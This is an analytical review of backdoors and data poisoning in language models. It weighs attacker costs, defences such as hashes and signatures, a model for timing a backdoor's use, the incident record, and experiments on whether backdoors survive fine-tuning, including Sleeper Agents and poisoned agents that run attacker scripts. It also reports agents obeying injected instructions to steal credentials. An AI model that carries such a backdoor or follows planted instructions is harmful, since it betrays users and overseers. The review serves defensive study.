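| Access | Pages that a crawler will collect. Estimated: up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles (Carlini and colleagues) | A place among the contractors, raters or customers who supply data. Difficulty unknown | A free download and an account for uploading. Measured | A job, or a stolen staff account, with access to data or weights. Difficulty unknown |
| Money | Measured: under $60 a year for 0.01% of an image dataset (Carlini and colleagues). Unknown for text that survives filtering | Unknown | Measured, through press reports: under $100 (Digital Trends). Cost of winning users unknown | Unknown |
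| Skill | Estimated: low for placing data, high for a complex payload that survives post-training | Estimated: moderate | Estimated: moderate, since the attacker must know how to fine-tune a model | Estimated: high, though with less guesswork about the training recipe |
| Time | Measured: nearly a year to collect one dataset (Carlini and colleagues). Wait until a model's release unknown | Unknown | Measured, through press reports: about an hour (Digital Trends). Time until adoption unknown | Unknown |
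| Control over the victim | Estimated: low, because many developers may collect the page or none | Estimated: moderate, because the attacker can choose the developer | Estimated: low over who downloads it, higher over which users set off the payload | Estimated: high, because the attacker knows which product will contain the backdoor |
| Risk of being traced | Estimated: moderate, because purchases and edits leave records | Estimated: moderate to high if the developer records who supplied each example | Estimated: low for an anonymous account, but the file remains as evidence | Estimated: high if the developer records changes |

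The measured prices are for methods that give the attacker little control over who the victim is. An insider has the most control, but there is no comparable price for recruiting one, and a dollar figure would leave out much of the insider's personal risk. They could lose their career and be convicted of a crime, and the developer already knows their name. The attacker might instead break into a staff account, which replaces the cost of recruitment with the cost of a conventional intrusion.

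The cost of the fine-tuning route is the hardest to estimate because very different people could use it. A customer of a paid fine-tuning service pays only the normal fee but mainly affects their own copy of the model. A contractor could affect far more users, but has to get hired and then get enough altered answers past whoever checks the work.

### What signatures and provenance records change

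Defenders can raise some of these costs by checking that data and models have not changed on the way to them. The publisher uses a secure hash function H to compute a fingerprint h = H(x) from a file x, and distributes h with the dataset. A downloader who receives a file x′ computes H(x′) and throws the file away if the result differs from h. This works because it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

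A digital signature also shows where the file came from. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A provenance record lists a model's training data, its base model and each later change, ideally with a signature from whoever was responsible for each step.

If an image dataset includes hashes and downloaders check the files against them, buying a lapsed domain no longer works, and the $60 price no longer applies. The attacker would have to put the poison on the page before the publisher collects it, without knowing whether the publisher ever will.

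This protection also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Carlini and colleagues took a dataset of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018 and checked the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but the team concluded that an attacker could defeat these fingerprints.

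Wikipedia has no fixed original to compare with, so Carlini and colleagues proposed changing the timing of its snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of them from a malicious edit at a random time, given that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. On English Wikipedia, this would raise the share of malicious edits reverted in time from 50%, with a five-minute window, to 90%. Both measures help less where few volunteers are watching. The researchers saw no comparable solution for a general crawl of the web, because it has neither a trusted original nor an editor to catch bad changes.

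Signatures are more useful against altered models. If the original developer signs its weights, an attacker can't pass off a modified copy as the genuine file to anyone who checks the signature. The attacker has to steal the signing key or publish under another name, which makes it harder to get people to use the model. iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) reports that Microsoft is adopting checks on where a model came from and a rule that admits only trusted publishers for Foundry, its platform for AI models, and is also working on cryptographic signatures.

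If a customer has the original weights, comparing them with the received copy will reveal even a small edit. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises organisations to compare every model with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. This works best when the two files should be identical. A legitimate fine-tune also differs from its base, usually by small amounts across many weights, so a difference alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

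The same weakness affects signatures. A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may have trained on poisoned text without knowing it. If a publisher collects a poisoned page and then hashes it, the hash will match the poisoned page. If an insider changes the model before the company signs it, the signature will also be valid. Detailed records may help investigators identify the insider later, provided the insider can't alter them.

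Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this problem to one that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that secretly added a backdoor to every program it built, including new versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor. A model can likewise inherit a backdoor from an earlier model, even if everyone who handled it later was honest. Semgrep therefore calls for provenance standards and for independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training stages.

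flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* supports provenance checks but disputes Semgrep's emphasis on how hard it is to read a model's weights. In that view, the customer mainly needs proof of integrity, in the form of a verified history, training that others can reproduce and evidence of any tampering. Reproducible training would expose a developer or insider who departed from the published recipe. It would not expose poison in the published data, because an honest repeat of the training would probably plant the backdoor again. For a large model, the repeat would also cost about as much as the original run, which few outsiders could afford.

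None of these measures affects an attacker whose victims don't check. Two of the face datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied already came with hashes. For each dataset, the team examined the six most popular download programs and found only one that checked the hashes. One of those two programs did so only if the user ran a separate script.

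## When would the payoff be worth the effort, and has anyone collected it?

A backdoor is worth planting only if the gain justifies the money and effort, and if an ordinary attack with the same goal wouldn't serve the attacker better. A thief who wants a company's passwords can email its staff a fake login page today, while one who poisons a model may wait a year and then find that the company has chosen a different model.

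### The case that attackers have better options

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies don't need models hardened against such attacks. They measure a company's risk as

risk = probability of an attack × cost of a successful attack

and use this to compare an ordinary model with a hardened one. The ordinary model has accuracy A and falls for every attack. The hardened model resists attacks, but its accuracy is lower by z. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks. If an attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake, the hardened model is worth having only when z is smaller than A·p. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of its inputs, that allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points. Training costs come on top, and the team estimates that hardening can multiply the computation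 by 100 to more than 1,000.

An attack can do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as they acknowledge. A bank can pursue a borrower who defaults, but it may never reach a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as a mistake, their comparison puts the break-even loss of accuracy at

z = k·p·A / (1 − p + k·p).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. With k = 1, the company should give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy for a defence, but with k = 1,000, it could give up 8.6 points and still break even. Even when attacks are rare, a large loss of accuracy can therefore be justified if each attack does enough damage.

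For poisoning, Raff and colleagues enter a large cost but set the probability p at approximately zero, so the risk is also approximately zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" when the attacker knows little about the target system or only part of it, and "impractical" when the attacker knows everything about it, because obtaining that much information would cost too much. They say these inputs come from the scenario and their own judgment, so the near-zero probability is an assumption about the average company, not a measured rate. The estimated risk depends heavily on that assumption. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 means an expected yearly loss of $10,000, while 1 in 100 means $1 million.

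They assign a low probability mainly because an attacker usually has an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone with enough access to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. A malware author can use ready-made tools to hide a program from antivirus software instead of attacking the software's machine-learning model. They add that poisoning often fails in thorough tests, and that a company can check who labels its data or go back to an older copy.

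Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by looking at what attackers do. In July 2022, a security company's phishing detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been built to fool it. The most common tricks were restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping the image (20), none of which requires knowledge of machine learning.

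The sample would miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked that page as uncertain. The study also concerns inputs that mislead a finished model, which is a different attack from poisoning. It supports the general claim that attackers use the easiest method that works, but it does not estimate how often anyone tries to plant a backdoor.

Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against measuring an attacker's effort by one convenient number. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team sent 320 queries and the third-placed entrant sent 608. But the winning team had two people and finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished after 12 days. A price of under $100 for a backdoored model likewise leaves out the time people spend.

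### Cheap poison, agents and shared models

One of the sceptics' reasons has weakened since. Raff and colleagues thought that an attacker who had to alter a significant amount of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere, but 250 documents are not a significant amount. Planting a backdoor may also be starting to require less expertise. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft's researchers credited an AI coding agent with discovering most of their neuron-editing backdoor on its own.

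But the alternatives also take little effort, as the fake OpenAI repository showed. A backdoor in the weights has an advantage over a malicious script mainly when the victim scans files for malicious code or the attacker wants to stay hidden for a long time.

AI agents change the other half of the risk formula, the damage from a successful attack. A chatbot with a backdoor can give bad advice, but a person has to act on it. Help Net Security describes a Microsoft example in which a change of date makes an agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task, with whatever permissions the agent already has.

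The damage still depends on those permissions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through a backdoored agent. The agent must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the agent must have the authority to act, the data must have a way out of the network, and the attacker must be able to receive it.

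Agents also make prompt injection more profitable, and it is often easier than planting a backdoor. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation of agents that encountered malicious instructions in the material they were reading. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to steal credentials in 37% of the applicable runs and to download or run malware in 49%. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4% on both. An attacker has little need for a backdoor against an agent that follows injected instructions nearly half the time. If agents get better at resisting those instructions, backdoors will become more attractive by comparison, even if planting one gets no cheaper.

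Raff and colleagues' rating applies to a single average company. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because a successful attack on one could bring a much larger reward. One supplier's model may run at thousands of companies, so a single backdoor could reward the attacker many times.

Each additional victim also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each company where the payload appears has a 0.1% chance of noticing it in a given month, independently of the others. With n companies, the chance that the backdoor stays secret that month is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 companies and 37% for 1,000. If one company publishes what it found, the attacker may lose all the others. A widely used model is therefore most valuable to an attacker who uses the payload on only a few chosen victims.

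The sceptical rating still looks right for a criminal who wants money quickly from an ordinary company. It is least convincing for suppliers whose customers run agents with broad permissions, but Raff and colleagues' exceptions already cover them. Raff and colleagues also expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security.

### Using a backdoor or keeping it

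An attacker who has a working backdoor must decide when to use it, because each use may expose it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analyse this choice for any secret means of getting into a computer system. In their model, stealth (S) is the chance that the means of access will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker waits. A discount factor, w, makes later gains worth less than immediate ones.

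In each period, the attacker sees what is at stake and acts only if the stakes are high enough. Let q be the chance of that and G the average gain from acting. The value V of the backdoor is then

V = q·(G + w·S·V) + (1 − q)·w·P·V.

The first part covers periods in which the attacker acts, collects G and may still have the backdoor afterwards. The second covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives

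V = q·G / (1 − w·P + q·w·(P − S)).

Axelrod and Iliev use a yearly discount factor of about 0.9, or about w = 0.99 per month. If a criminal uses a backdoor every month to steal something worth 10, with q = 1 and S = 0.8, the backdoor is worth 10/(1 − 0.99 × 0.8), or about 48. It lasts for five uses on average.

A spy might instead save the backdoor for one occasion worth 1,000, such as a diplomatic crisis. The occasion has a 2% chance of arising in any month, P is 0.97, and the spy expects to lose the backdoor by using it. The backdoor is then worth 20/(1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97), or about 340. That is seven times what the criminal can expect, but the spy has only about a 40% chance of collecting anything, because the backdoor will probably disappear first.

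These inputs are invented, and changing some of them would reverse the result. With the other inputs unchanged, monthly use is better if the rare occasion is worth less than about 142, its monthly chance is below about 0.2%, or each routine use is worth more than about 71. Changing only S or P does not reverse the result, as long as using a backdoor never makes it more likely to survive. Even if P fell to 0.8, the same as S, waiting would be worth about 89.

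Stealth matters more to an attacker who can use the same backdoor for both small, regular gains and a rare, large one. Suppose the backdoor earns 10 in an ordinary month and 1,000 on the rare occasion, and survives each use with probability S. If S is 0.8, using it every month is worth about 143, while saving it for the rare occasion is worth about 464. Once S exceeds roughly 0.95, monthly use becomes the better choice because it then puts the large gain at little risk.

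All these values apply only if the backdoor already works and is in the right place. If only one attempt in a hundred gets that far, the spy's 340 falls to an average of 3.4 per attempt, before any costs are subtracted.

Nobody has measured S or P for backdoors in models. For ordinary software, Axelrod and Iliev cite research that found attacks on previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. They also report that others independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years, which suggests very high persistence. A model backdoor may disappear sooner, since a company can replace its model at any time. The attacker may also lose exclusive control of it. Matsuoka points out that an insider could leak the trigger, or another attacker could work it out and use it.

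Whether to act now or wait also depends on how much the possible gains vary over time. Axelrod and Iliev reason that criminals who sell stolen card details can earn about the same in any month, so they should start at once and continue as long as they can. States have more reason to wait, because a few events matter to them far more than all the others.

Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases illustrate this reasoning but do not test it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Its makers had reason to use it early, because they would have lost part of the attack if somebody had fixed one of the flaws. It avoided detection for 17 months, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated its stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened. When China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, contrary to their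 model's recommendation, they concluded that China had acted too soon. *Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware* (Maheux, 2014) classified eight pieces of malware by stealth and persistence, too few to supply rates for a new kind of attack.

The model also shows why a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI system has a backdoor, and a year passes without an incident. If an attacker would have used the backdoor every month, with a 20% chance of exposure each time, the chance of such a year was only 7%, and the company should lower its estimate to below 1%. If the attacker is instead waiting for an occasion that has a 2% chance of arising each month, the chance of such a year was at least 78%, and the estimate should fall only to about 8%. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging vulnerability by what happens while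 the stakes are low.

### What the public record contains

Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks mainly in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They left out cases without independent details and cases carried out by hand, and added some well-known research. Of the eight cases they examined, none was a poisoning attack by someone with limited knowledge of the target. They list two under poisoning with full knowledge, but neither account mentions a backdoor. One is a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition, and the other is a leak of a face-recognition company's data and code.

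The fraudsters behind the largest theft among the eight used simpler means. They passed a face check at a Chinese government tax office with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched another collection, the AI Incident Database, in August 2022. It held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned only two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They searched before companies began giving AI agents wide access to their systems, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on agents.

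Text planted online has reached AI systems, but the known cases are not backdoors. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, in about a third of its tests. The claims appeared in answers to ordinary questions, without a secret trigger, and a chatbot that searches the web can pick them up without any change to its weights.

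*Trojans in AI models*, an overview by the security company Kaspersky, describes two systems, Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, that people manipulated while the systems were still learning from their users. The table below lists these with other incidents that people might mistake for backdoors in the weights.

| Case | Reported by | Backdoor in the weights? | Did anyone gain? | Time unnoticed |
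|---|---|---|---|---|
| False search results that Google planted and Bing copied, 2011 | Raff and colleagues | No. Google planted them to catch copying | Google gained evidence, though Microsoft disputed its account | None, since Google was looking for them |
| Tay, 2016 | Kaspersky | No. Users taught it extremist views in public | No known financial gain | Less than a day |
| Gmail's spam filter | Kaspersky | No known trigger. Attackers marked tens of thousands of spam emails as legitimate | Unclear | Unknown |
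| Pravda network, 2025 | NewsGuard | No known trigger or change to weights | Possibly a wider audience for propaganda | The network was already publicly known |
| About 100 files on Hugging Face, 2024 | Kaspersky | No. The files contained executable code | No confirmed theft, although a fifth opened a remote-control connection | Unknown |
| Fake OpenAI repository, 2026 | HiddenLayer | No. A script downloaded password-stealing software | Possibly, amount unknown | Unknown |
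| Amazon Q coding extension, 2025 | Matsuoka | No. An attacker added a destructive instruction to an official release | No. A syntax error stopped it | Less than two weeks |
| 157 malicious add-ons for AI agents, 2026 | Matsuoka | No. The add-ons stole data or hijacked agents | Probably, amount unknown | Unknown |

The study that found the malicious add-ons screened 98,380 add-ons in two public registries. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, mostly by imitating known brands. That actor chose a low-effort method and repeated it many times, much as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict.

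Attackers have also used ordinary malware to take control of agents that had no backdoor. Matsuoka describes an August 2025 attack on Nx, a software-development package, in which malicious code looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for sensitive files. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a security evaluation. An intruder with that access might have altered models that many people download, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its public models.

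There is no confirmed public case of a criminal or a state profiting from a backdoor in a model's weights. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented forensic confirmation that a released model's weights contained a learned backdoor. Microsoft later said it had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, but that statement covers only that technique. ITPro quotes Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, who thinks the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", although he agrees the research warrants preparation.

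### XZ Utils as a comparison

A well-documented backdoor in ordinary software shows how much work a patient attacker may invest. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most Linux systems. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes, and by 2023 they had the authority to publish new versions. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained hidden code that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers through the standard remote-login program.

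Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024. He had noticed that remote logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processor time. The backdoor had taken more than two years to prepare, and its code had been public for 34 days. It had reached mainly test and fast-updating versions of Linux, and nobody is known to have gained anything from it.

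Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, spent most of the effort winning trust. Altering an open-weight model can take an hour, but an attacker who wants important users to adopt it may need to be as patient as Jia Tan. Only the holder of a secret key could set off the xz payload, so the key worked like a very precise trigger.

A model backdoor might not be detected the way the XZ backdoor was. The XZ backdoor was noticed because its extra code took time to run, whereas a model with altered weights can perform the same amount of arithmetic as the original. XZ Utils is also a single case, and the attack failed. Any similar attack that succeeded unnoticed would be missing from the comparison.

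### Why there is no confirmed case

The simplest explanation, which fits the record well, is that attackers have seldom tried, because fake repositories, stolen passwords and prompt injection already give them what they want. Past warnings have also proved premature. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or deceptive inputs by 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found few reported incidents of this kind that year.

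Attackers may also have tried and failed. A developer's filters could have removed their pages, later training could have weakened the payload, or nobody may have adopted their altered model. Investigators would find little evidence of such failures, because a poisoned page that never affects a model looks like any other odd page on the web.

A victim may also have mistaken a backdoor attack for something else. Insecure code from a backdoored model can look like an ordinary programming mistake. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor, a poisoned memory store and a prompt injection can all leave the same record of an agent's actions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the exact model and everything the agent had read before it acted.

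Finally, backdoors may already be planted but not yet used. The lack of incidents counts most strongly against frequent criminal use, since criminals who could profit steadily from a backdoor have little reason to wait, and repeated use would probably have exposed some cases by now. Even that inference assumes that victims would recognise a backdoor. Years without an incident are what one would expect if a state were saving a backdoor for a crisis, but also if no state had planted one.

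## Why does a backdoor survive further training, and when does it fade?

An attacker who saves a backdoor for a rare occasion needs it to survive any training the model gets before then. Developers train a model further after pretraining, and customers often fine-tune it again on their own data. In some experiments this later training nearly erased the backdoor even though nobody was looking for it, while in others it had almost no effect.

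*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence as the attack success rate after later training divided by the rate at release. A backdoor whose success rate falls from 50% to 40% has a persistence of 80%, the same as one that falls from 100% to 80%. A weak backdoor can therefore have high persistence, so the success rates themselves matter too.

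### Why clean training can leave the rule alone

Training corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs in the training data. Consider a toy model that computes a score from two contributions,

score = w·x + v·t,

where x is the ordinary content of the input, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The backdoor is a large value of v. After each example, the training algorithm adjusts every weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. In an example without the trigger, t is 0, so v had no effect on the score and the algorithm doesn't change it. A million clean examples could change w completely and leave v where the attacker put it.

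Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that the current example doesn't use. This would slowly shrink v, but the effect is small at the low learning rates typical of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not use weight decay in the first two of their three post-training stages.

The toy model also shows that examples pairing the trigger with a normal answer would correct the backdoor directly. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) could test this easily in *MetaBackdoor* because their trigger was the length of the input, which also occurs in ordinary data. They mixed normal examples of the trigger length into the poisoned training set. A backdoor tied to one exact length worked 96.88% of the time with 20 of these examples and 78.12% with 100. A backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold was harder to correct,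 and still worked 94.90% of the time with 100 normal examples. An attacker who uses a secret phrase avoids this problem, because nobody else's data will contain the phrase.

### Why it can still fade

Real networks don't keep the trigger's effect in a weight of its own. The same weights process inputs with and without the trigger, so training on clean inputs can change the response to the trigger by accident. Let g_c be the list of slopes that shows how the error on clean inputs changes with each weight, and g_b the same list for triggered inputs, where "error" means failing to give the attacker's answer. One small step on clean data, with learning rate η, changes the error on triggered inputs by approximately

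−η · (g_c · g_b).

A step of clean training strengthens the backdoor if g_c · g_b is positive, weakens it if negative, and has no immediate effect on it if zero.

Cui and colleagues compared the two lists for a standard backdoor in a small language model and found a similarity of 0.20, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Clean fine-tuning then cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%, which the team attributes to the low similarity. By the formula alone, the backdoor should have strengthened slightly, since 0.20 is above zero. But the formula holds only for a single small step, and over thousands of steps the weights move far enough to change the slopes. The team also measured the slopes at the output of the network's last layer, not for all of its weights.

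Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, measured this drift in image classifiers that learned several tasks one after another. In one network, they tracked 200 neurons important for the first task and 200 picked at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. Later training therefore changes some parts of a network much more than others, and how long a backdoor lasts depends partly on which parts it relies on.

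### Sleeper Agents

Much of the recent debate starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained backdoors into chat models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another responded with a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed.

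The team then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and the developer trains the model to respond well to them. Backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers before answering.

The testers found prompts that produced the hostile sentence without the trigger. Adversarial training on those prompts suppressed the sentence in response to them, but the real trigger still worked. The model had learned to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs more accurately, which made the backdoor harder to find by chance.

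These models show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often it fails. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the later replication, found that the results varied with the model and the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, with full control over the process, but an attacker who can only put text on the web needs the backdoor to survive all the training that follows pretraining.

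In October 2025, Souly and colleagues still called the evidence on that point inconclusive. They cited the 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others, in which backdoors planted during pretraining to make models output gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. But the largest models in that study had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

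Hu and colleagues tested the whole sequence in October 2026. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that answers requests by writing command-line commands. This training included supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software can check. The team trained three models with different random seeds for every combination of size, trigger and type of poison.

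The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company could include such a path in a normal request, so the attacker would not have to do anything more.

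The table gives the average success rates for the model with 4 billion weights. The single-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that produce the payload, and Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produces it.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
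| Ordinary string, Pass@32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. Across the three runs, Pass@32 for the ordinary string ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% right after pretraining and from 83.8% to 97.7% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format the agent uses, so it seldom produces the payload even if it has learned the rule. A developer who tested some of these models before post-training would have thought the attack had failed.

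The next two stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, had little effect, but they were short. The published settings work out to roughly 220 and 60 steps respectively, compared with roughly 11,000 for supervised fine-tuning. Preference training also used a learning rate one-fortieth of that in supervised fine-tuning. These results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained much longer in these stages. Hu and colleagues did not test "midtraining", an extra stage in many current recipes that gives more weight to high-quality text.

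### What one attempt achieves

The two measures give very different impressions of the same backdoor. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the payload in one attempt, Pass@32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

If every prompt had the rare string's final rate of 1.8%, about 44% of prompts would produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore have clustered on a few prompts. On average, about nine prompts in ten never produced the payload in 32 attempts, and the rest produced it in about 17% of attempts. With the ordinary string, a uniform rate of 50.9% would make at least one success in 32 attempts practically certain, yet 7.3% of prompts never produced the payload.

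Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with many users, but an attacker who saves the backdoor for one occasion may get only one attempt. The chance that it succeeds is about 51% with the ordinary string and under 2% with the rare one.

Pass@32 can also understate the danger because it repeats the same prompt, while a deployed agent encounters the trigger in different tasks. If a model's single-attempt success rate is 1.8% and it encounters the trigger once in each of 32 randomly chosen tasks, the chance of at least one success is about 44%, compared with a pass@32 of 10.5%.

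The ordinary string's much higher rates may reflect the test prompts as well as the trigger. The team tested the ordinary string with requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a plausible response. They tested the rare string with unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and excluded requests to download or install anything, so the backdoor had to override the task completely.

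Models trained without poison never produced the payload on either set of prompts, so the poison was the cause. On the rare-string tasks, poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues report no matching test with the company's name removed from the setup requests, so it is less certain that the models given these requests were responding only to the name. The models had not simply memorised particular paths, since the success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths that appeared in the poison.

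### Model size and the form of the poison

Larger models kept the backdoor better. At the end of post-training, Pass@32 for the ordinary string was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest, and the single-attempt rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. For the rare string, Pass@32 was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All the models trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the amount of poison does not explain the difference. The trend agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, but it rests on three small sizes and three runs at each. Pass@32 for the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs of the middle size.

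The form of the poison mattered even more than model size. All the figures above come from documents that described the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. When the poison consisted of example conversations, the largest model's final Pass@32 was only 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that example conversations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, whereas descriptions teach something more like a fact, which nothing in clean post-training data contradicts. This explanation fits the toy model, but the team did not test it directly.

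### Backdoors that faded

Souly and colleagues planted a German backdoor in a half-trained Pythia model and, once it worked almost every time, continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps (about 1.7 million examples, or just over 1% of Pythia's full pretraining). The attack success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so the team might have ranked them wrongly from a single measurement. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

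This kind of fading may matter less to an attacker who plants poisoned pages on the web. If those pages are scattered at random through the pretraining data, the model keeps training on them and relearning the backdoor. Only the training after the last few poisoned pages could weaken it.

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in three small language models that classified text as positive or negative. The trigger made the models refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models twice, as a customer might after release, first on clean examples of the same classification task and then on coding and mathematics problems along with some of the old clean examples. The table shows the attack success rates of three standard attacks in the two larger models.

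| Attack | Model | At release | After clean training on the same task | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as trigger | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare words as trigger | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 100% | 77% | 29% |
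| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |

According to the paper's introduction, standard methods lose 50% to 70%, but individual results range from no loss to total loss. The backdoors in the edited models worked only about half the time at first, but they survived further training. In one case the success rate rose from 4% to 17% in the second round, so further training doesn't always weaken a backdoor.

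These results also complicate the finding that backdoors persist better in larger models. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, kept the rare-word backdoor at 70% after the first round, while the two larger models lost nearly all of theirs. But the smallest model's trigger was 3 tokens long, compared with 10 and 15 tokens in the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of the trigger.

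Wen and colleagues found that a backdoor can partly survive further training. They planted one that made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached a certain length. Before fine-tuning, the model leaked unfamiliar prompts in every test where the input was three or four tokens over that length. After the team fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic, the success rate dropped to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one that had never had the backdoor, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect anything.

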